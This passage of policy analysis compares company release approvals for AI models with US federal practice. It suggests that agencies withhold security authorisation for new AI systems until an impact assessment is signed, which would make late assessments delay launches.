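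The power to stop a release works best in companies because a new model normally stays unreleased until someone approves it. Many federal systems were already running when the April deadline arrived, so an official had to take the unwelcome step of switching them off. Agencies could copy the companies' approach for new systems. Federal rules already require an official to authorise an information system's security before it operates, but OMB keeps that process separate from its AI safeguards. If agencies withheld the authorisation until someone had signed the AI impact assessment, a late assessment would automatically delay the launch, though systems already in use would still need an official willing to switch them off.
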